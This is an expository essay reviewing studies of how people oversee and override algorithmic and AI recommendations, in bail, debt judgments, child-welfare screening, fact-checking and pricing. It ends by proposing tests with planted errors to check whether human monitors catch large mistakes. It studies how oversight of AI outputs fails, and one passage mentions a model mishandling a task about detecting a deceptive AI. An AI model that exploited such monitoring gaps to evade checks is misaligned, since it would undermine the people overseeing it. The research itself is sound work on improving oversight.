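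In radiology, the value of AI help seems to depend partly on what else the doctor can see. Angelova and colleagues report that Agarwal and others found no average improvement when radiologists got an algorithm's predictions, unless they also got contextual information. Like the evidence on bail decisions, this finding compares right and wrong decisions and doesn't measure how large the AI's errors were.

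### Mistakes that people can check against a document

Even without private information, law students were much better than the nursing students at catching an AI's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the company that owns the debt can ask the court for a default judgment. Staff then have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment.

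Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant reads the case file, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement, and quotes the passages it relied on. Each student had up to 10 minutes for each of 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 26 percent less time on each requirement. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

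Students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the study's seven requirements. For the date of the last payment, unaided students were right 78 percent of the time, the assistant 87 percent and students with the assistant 88 percent. The advantage over the assistant is too small to be sure of, but the students' overrides didn't make the results worse, as those in Zurich did.

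De-Arteaga and colleagues make a distinction that helps to explain this. In some tasks, the correct answer already exists and a person can find it. In others, such as predicting whether a defendant will come to court, some of the uncertainty can't be eliminated. The students' task was of the first kind. The assistant's mistakes were misreadings of a document that they could read too, so they could correct them without any extra information. They could look for the date of a last payment in the file, and a quotation took them straight to the page. A nurse who doubts a prediction can't look up the answer in this way and has to judge what the patient's data means.

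Worledge and colleagues counted each recommendation as right or wrong, so they can't say whether students missed the worst ones more often. They did grade the defects in the cases themselves. The counts below follow from the detection rates they report:

| Defect in the company's case | Found without the assistant | Found with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Should prevent the judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
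| Should reduce the amount | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Company could fix it | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 |

Unaided students found the minor defects more often than the serious ones, which looks a little like the Zurich pattern. But there were so few serious defects that the difference may be due to chance, and the seriousness of a defect isn't the same as the size of an AI's error.

A company's request for judgment is also a recommendation, from an interested party, and court staff are supposed to reject defective ones. The court's own record is more worrying, because it granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including 6 that Worledge and colleagues found had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The students showed that a careful reader could find these defects in the file, but they had more than twice as long and a checklist.

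### Which studies can test for shrinking overrides

Only studies that grade errors by size can show whether people correct the largest ones least. Few of these do, and those that do differ in what people knew:

| | Private information | What the researchers graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sele and Chugunova (Zurich) | No | Size of error | Larger errors got fewer and smaller overrides |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues (child welfare) | Yes | Size of error, against a recalculated score | Correction grew with the error when scores were too low |
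| Mathews and Diamantopoulos (sales) | Probably | Size of error | Larger errors got more overrides |
| Fildes and Goodwin (sales) | Often | Size of override | Larger overrides helped more |
| Morey, Rayo and Woods (nursing) | None reported | Degree of error | Worse predictions did more harm |
| Angelova and colleagues (bail) | Yes | Right or wrong | Most judges did worse than the algorithm |
| Worledge and colleagues (debt cases) | No | Right or wrong | People caught most mistakes |

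In the top three rows, only people who knew something the model had missed responded more to larger errors. This private information may explain the difference, but there are only three studies, and they differ in almost every other way too. The hotline workers and the forecasters were experienced, had real responsibilities and worked on cases where the model's errors were not randomly assigned. Any of these differences might matter as much as the private information.

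The bail and debt cases also show that private information does not fully explain who corrects a model well. Judges mostly misused their private information, while law students did well without any. The hotline workers and the law students could both check the model against reliable facts, such as a family's true history or a date in a contract. The judges had to guess what their information meant.

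An experiment could separate these possibilities. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to randomly show workers wrong scores in real abuse cases, but researchers could give experienced call workers a set of past calls instead. They could randomly set the error in each score to 0, 4 or 12 points and let only half of the workers open the records. If the workers with records overrode more scores as the error grew and the other workers did not, access to the records would explain the difference. However, workers might behave differently when no child is at risk, a drawback that De-Arteaga and colleagues see in any test with hypothetical calls.

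## Changing when and how people can override

The hotline workers in Pennsylvania could check a risk score against a family's records. Many monitors have no comparable information, and their employers may be unable to supply it. But an organisation can still change when the monitor sees the recommendation, what else is on the screen, how far the monitor can adjust the recommendation, and which cases a person reviews. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but they mostly measured average accuracy, which can rise even if people keep missing the worst errors.

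### Estimating before seeing the recommendation

If seeing a number pulls people's answers towards it, one remedy is to have them commit to an answer before they see the number. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a prison-risk tool used in Catalonia. Officials almost always accept RisCanvi's assessments, which is worrying because only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend, and officials don't see that figure when they use the tool.

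In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain each judged three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that pointed the same way, either towards guilt or towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

About half of the participants saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or modified it, then gave a final judgment with the rating off the screen. The others gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. When they gave a judgment or modified a rating, they chose between a high, medium and low probability of guilt. In the case where the AI was wrong, they answered as follows:

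| | AI's rating first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating off the screen:** right | 37% | 66% |
| **Rating on the screen:** right | 34% | 43% |
| Halfway ("medium") | 46% | 43% |
| Same as the AI | 20% | 14% |

Of the people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 abandoned a correct answer. The judge-first group's final score of 43 percent isn't clearly better than the other group's 34 percent (p = 0.26).

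Across both groups, 125 of the 150 participants (83 percent) overrode the AI's wrong rating. Of those 125, 67 moved only to "medium", halfway to the answer that the witnesses supported. They apparently noticed that something was wrong but did not correct the rating enough.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of them with a wrong rating. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements, and participants now estimated the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average estimate was 18 among people who had not yet seen the wrong rating and 28 among people who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong rating therefore shifted estimates by 9 or 10 points, even after it had left the screen.

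Judging first again did not improve the answers people gave when they could see the rating. In that step, 31 percent of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30 percent of the others.

Estimating first has helped in other experiments. In one by Green and Chen, cited by Agudo and colleagues, people who predicted a defendant's behaviour before and after seeing an algorithm's score were more accurate than those who saw the score first. In the apartment-price experiments, estimating first also removed the harm that the model's formula had done. It is unclear why people held on to their own estimates with apartment prices but not in the criminal cases.

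Every wrong rating in the criminal cases was the opposite of what the witnesses suggested, so the experiments tested only large, visible errors. Without small errors for comparison, they can't show whether judging first stops overrides from shrinking as errors grow.

An organisation could still get some use out of the first estimates if it kept them. In the first experiment, 49 people contradicted the wrong rating before they saw it, but only 32 did so fully afterwards. A second reader who received both answers could have reviewed all 49 disagreements. Agudo and colleagues propose a similar process in which a person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and an outside auditor or a committee settles any differences. This can't help when the person and the model make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to settle.

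### Telling people what the algorithm ignores

A shop manager who doesn't know whether a sales forecast includes next week's promotion can't tell whether to raise it. Counting the promotion twice is as bad as leaving it out. Many people in this position seem to give the algorithm about the same weight every time.

In the second experiment of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong told participants which features the algorithm used, which also revealed what it left out. This helped participants judge how to depart from the algorithm's predictions, and it reduced prediction error by 25 percent.

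The remedy should help most with large errors if those errors come from something the algorithm ignores. A manager who knows that the forecast leaves out promotions can make big changes in weeks with a promotion and leave the other weeks alone. But the 25 percent is an overall figure, so it doesn't show whether people corrected the largest errors more.

A list of features would probably have made no difference in Zurich, because participants already knew that the model used only the profile in front of them, and they had no private information to add. Showing people what a model ignores may also backfire. The formula in the apartment-price experiments revealed this too, and people who saw it corrected the model's prices for the oddest flats less. The list may have avoided this harm because it is shorter than a formula and gives people no reason to believe that an extra bathroom is worth $350,000.

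In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop people from averaging altogether. Their intervention encouraged participants to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm, and it cut prediction error by 34 percent. The shop manager would ask how much the promotion will add to the forecast, instead of what total sales will be.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people that question and using their answer as an input to the algorithm, so that the person no longer sets the final number. It presents a mathematical proof that this gives more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast, provided that people's judgments contain random error. A manager who forecasts total sales can misjudge ordinary demand as well as the effect of the promotion, whereas estimating only the promotion's effect leaves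 ordinary demand to the algorithm, which already predicts it well. The narrower question also makes it harder to count the same evidence twice.

### Putting limits on the algorithm or the person

Some mistakes are so extreme that a fixed rule can catch them. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a rule in which a person sets a bound and otherwise leaves the algorithm alone. Their example is a petrol station whose manager caps the price at $5.00 a gallon because the station around the corner charges $4.80:

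final price = the smaller of the algorithm's price and the cap

A $5.00 price cap lowers a recommendation of $5.10 by 10 cents and a recommendation of $6.00 by a dollar. Above the cap, the override grows dollar for dollar with the recommendation, and software can apply it without anyone paying attention. If the manager chooses the cap before seeing a recommendation, they also can't anchor on one.

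But a bound catches only errors that look extreme. It does not stop a recommendation of $4.90 when the best price is $4.20, and no sensible bound in Zurich would have stopped a recommendation of 55 for a student who placed at the 95th percentile. A bound also does harm when an extreme recommendation is right. If the price of crude oil has just jumped, $5.40 may be the correct price, and the cap would then cost the station money on every gallon.

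Chen and colleagues prove that a bound usually doesn't help if the algorithm approaches the best decision as it receives more data while the person's knowledge stays the same. They identify three situations in which a bound can help even with plenty of data. The algorithm may lack important knowledge, such as competitors' prices. It may rest on a wrong assumption, such as that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Or its data may contain errors, in which case a rule of thumb that barely depends on those data is a useful check.

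They also cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, in which merchants changed the recommendations of a central planning system. The changes reduced profit overall but raised it for products in their growth stage, which had little sales history. This fits the theory, since an algorithm can't get close to the best decision with little data. However, the proofs concern idealised analysts and don't show whether real managers choose good bounds.

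An organisation can also limit how much people can change a recommendation. Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that people are less averse to an algorithm when they have some control over its output. If a little control is enough for people to accept the algorithm, an employer might allow only small changes and so limit the damage from bad overrides.

Limiting how far people can change a prediction also limits good overrides. If the maximum change is 10 percentiles, someone who wrongly wants to move an accurate prediction by 30 can do only a third of the harm, but someone who correctly sees an error of 40 can remove only a quarter of it. Such a limit reduces algorithm aversion but makes large errors harder to correct, unless the person monitoring the algorithm can also refer a badly wrong case to someone with the power to change it fully.

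### Letting the algorithm decide when it is confident

If people make good recommendations worse, an organisation could show them only the doubtful ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested this on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could look things up online and earned more for accurate answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

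The researchers first calibrated these probabilities, so that about 80 percent of the statements with a probability of 0.8 really were true. If *x* is the AI's probability, then following the AI gives the right answer with a probability of

the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*

At 0.9 or 0.1, following the AI is right 90 percent of the time. At 0.5, it is a coin toss.

In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. When the probability was 0.5, they were right 62 percent of the time, so they knew or found out things that the probability didn't reflect. But when it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement with a probability of 1 than on one with a probability of 0.5.

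The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide outside that range and people decide inside it. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged statements under five arrangements:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, who see one of only three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, people without the AI otherwise | 74.7% |
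| AI when confident, people who see its probability otherwise | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time. Dividing the cases between people and the AI beat either one alone. Showing people the AI's probability for the doubtful cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of using a better model, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, was right 86.4 percent of the time on its own. Giving people the 13.9 percent of statements that fell in the doubtful range would raise accuracy to 86.7 percent.

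### When a confident prediction is badly wrong

Selective automation can prevent people from acting as an emergency brake on the AI's largest errors. If a statement is false and the AI gave it a probability of 0.95, the AI's error is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the most accurate of the five policies, every wrong decision that the AI makes alone has an error of at least 0.67, while no statement that reaches a person has an error above 0.69. People therefore see the moderate errors but almost none of the large ones. Because they never override the largest errors, this policy has a shrinking override built into it, despite being the most accurate.

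With GPT-5.6 Sol, the reported figures imply that about 8 of every 100 statements would get a wrong answer that no one reviews. The real number is probably closer to 3 or 4, because 12 of the model's 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers checked came from an incorrect or ambiguous label in the database.

Sending these cases to people wouldn't necessarily be better. In the arrangement with three levels, statements at the highest level were true 81 percent of the time, but people who saw that level were right only 78 percent of the time. Out of 100 such statements, the true ones they rejected must have outnumbered the false ones they caught by three. For example, they might have rejected 11 of the 81 true statements and caught 8 of the 19 false ones.

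Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Measured by accuracy alone, the result is a net loss of three correct answers. But if accepting a false statement does twice as much harm as rejecting a true one, the 8 catches count as 16 and outweigh the 11 spoiled answers. An organisation that cares more about preventing disasters than about average accuracy could reasonably keep people reviewing the confident cases. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method can serve goals other than accuracy.

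The policy also depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated. The researchers point out that a designer can recalibrate the probabilities if the cases change slowly. A sudden fault leaves no time for that. When the Pennsylvania tool missed part of a family's history, it could give a high-risk family a low score, and an automatic rule would have closed the case. The hotline workers often caught such scores because the cases still came to them. One precaution is to send people a random sample of the cases the AI would otherwise decide, without showing them its answer. This wouldn't stop most mistakes, but it could expose a fault before it affected thousands of decisions.

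Even without a fault, confidence can be a poor guide to where people are needed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions ranging from web searches to graduate-level science. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority answer from each question's human raters was right 49.9 percent of the time. Using confidence to decide whose answer to use raised accuracy to only 69.3 percent, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

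Any such method could have gained at most 8.9 points, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. The model's confidence didn't identify those questions. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Showing people less of the answer

Showing people a single recommendation encourages them to accept it, so an interface could offer something less final. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on questions where the model was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, and then gave their own. In the second, the model split the question into about nine parts, people answered the parts where its confidence was low, and the model combined all the answers into one.

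On the 122 test questions, people were right 28.4 percent of the time without help and 38.3 percent when shown two candidate answers, about the same as the model's 37.7 percent. Seeing two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance (p = 0.21).

Giving participants two answers didn't remove anchoring either. They tended to stick to the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, some relied on the suggestions instead of checking for themselves. The suggestions helped most when they reduced the work, for instance by giving people a specific claim to look for in a long text.

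Dividing up the question had less consistent results. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on web searches, but lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The 122 questions came from eight sources, so each of these figures is based on very few questions.

The method did not improve deception detection, because the model chose the wrong sub-questions. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced sub-questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI was deceiving anyone. A person who sees only the parts that a model has chosen can't correct a mistake in how it chose them.

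Xu and colleagues suggest that dividing up questions avoids overreliance because participants don't see the model's answers. But they also describe participants seeing its proposed answers to the parts, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. They graded answers only as right or wrong. They also gave people help only where the model was unsure, so they didn't test either method on the confident mistakes that an override must stop if it is to work as an emergency brake.

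An algorithm could also give no recommendation. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model an algorithm that picks out a few facts about a case and leaves the prediction to the person. People then have no recommendation to anchor on and don't have to read everything, but the choice of facts can still mislead them. If the algorithm highlights whatever is most unusual about a student, a sophisticated reader infers that the remaining facts are ordinary, while a naive one considers only the highlighted facts and may make too extreme a prediction. The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't show which kind of reader is more common.

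### Whether a human overseer makes bad tools acceptable

All of these designs assume that the algorithm should be in use and that the task is to oversee it better. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, disputes this assumption. He reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and argued that they share two flaws. First, most research finds that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, a government can adopt a faulty tool that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon, because everyone assumes that the overseer will catch the mistakes.

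One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court was worried about errors and bias but allowed judges to consult the tool when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in question partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it is, the court's worries still apply.

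A human overseer also gives institutions someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system are more responsible than the officers who failed to correct it.

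People catch an algorithm's mistakes when they can check its output against reliable records. The hotline workers did, as Green acknowledges, and so did the law students who reviewed debt cases. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too general.

But this reply does little to defend the policies. If a rule only requires a person with the power to override, a student with nine facts and a pre-filled box satisfies it as well as a hotline worker with a family's full history. The successes are a reason to ask for evidence about each arrangement, as Green proposes. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that its staff can oversee it, publish the evidence, and win public or democratic approval.

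He also argues that better oversight wouldn't answer every objection. If people oppose police facial recognition because it expands surveillance, catching all of its false matches wouldn't address their objection and would make the technology harder to oppose.

Where the evidence is unclear, his scheme would generally leave decisions to people alone. That default could also harm defendants and the public, because most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. An agency should have to show how well its staff decide without the tool as well as with it.

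### Testing monitors with planted errors

Green wants developers to test human oversight of a tool before it goes into use, first with lay people, who are cheaper to recruit, and then with the staff who will oversee it. The test would need to include errors of several sizes to answer the question from Zurich.

An organisation could start with a few hundred past cases whose outcomes it knows. It would shift the model's real recommendation for each case by 0, 10, 20 or 40 points, choosing the size and direction at random. The model's own errors would be unrelated to the shifts and would largely cancel out in the averages. If 50 monitors each judged 40 cases, there would be 500 decisions for each size of shift. That is enough to measure an override rate to within about 4 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely once the analysis allows for differences between monitors and between cases.

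For each size, the organisation would record the override rate and the average movement back towards the original recommendation, with unchanged cases counted as zero. A working emergency brake might produce results like these, which are made up:

| Planted error | Override rate | Average movement back | Share of planted error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | – |
| 10 | 40% | 2 | 20% |
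| 20 | 60% | 8 | 40% |
| 40 | 90% | 30 | 75% |

These monitors leave much of the small errors uncorrected, which may be acceptable. If the last row instead showed a rate of 35 percent and a movement of 1.5, overrides would be shrinking. The first row shows how often people interfere when nobody has planted an error. For those cases, the organisation should compare the final answers with the true outcomes to see whether the interference helps.

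Shifting a recommendation of 50 by 40 points to plant an error produces a 10 or a 90, so the largest planted errors would also be the most extreme numbers. Monitors might then react to the number instead of the mistake. The test should therefore include cases where the model correctly recommends 10 or 90. If monitors change a correct 90 as often as a wrong one, they are reacting only to the high number.

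Random shifts are also cruder than most real faults. A more realistic test would delete some of the model's inputs and let it recalculate, much as the fault in Pennsylvania did. Monitors who can see the missing facts should do well on these errors. The organisation should report the model's ordinary mistakes separately, since catching planted errors doesn't show that anyone can foresee the mistakes that come from unpredictable events.

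Monitors are likely to be more alert in a test than at work. The AI was wrong in a third of Agudo and colleagues' cases, whereas a good system might make a serious mistake once in several hundred cases. A second round with far fewer planted errors, spread over several days, would show how quickly attention fades. Testers could also use the same cases to compare designs, for example by giving half the monitors a list of what the algorithm ignores.

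Green recommends that agencies keep tracking overrides after launch. If the override rate then fell from 20 percent to 5, the model might have improved, or the staff might have stopped checking its recommendations. Testing the staff with a new set of planted errors would help show which.
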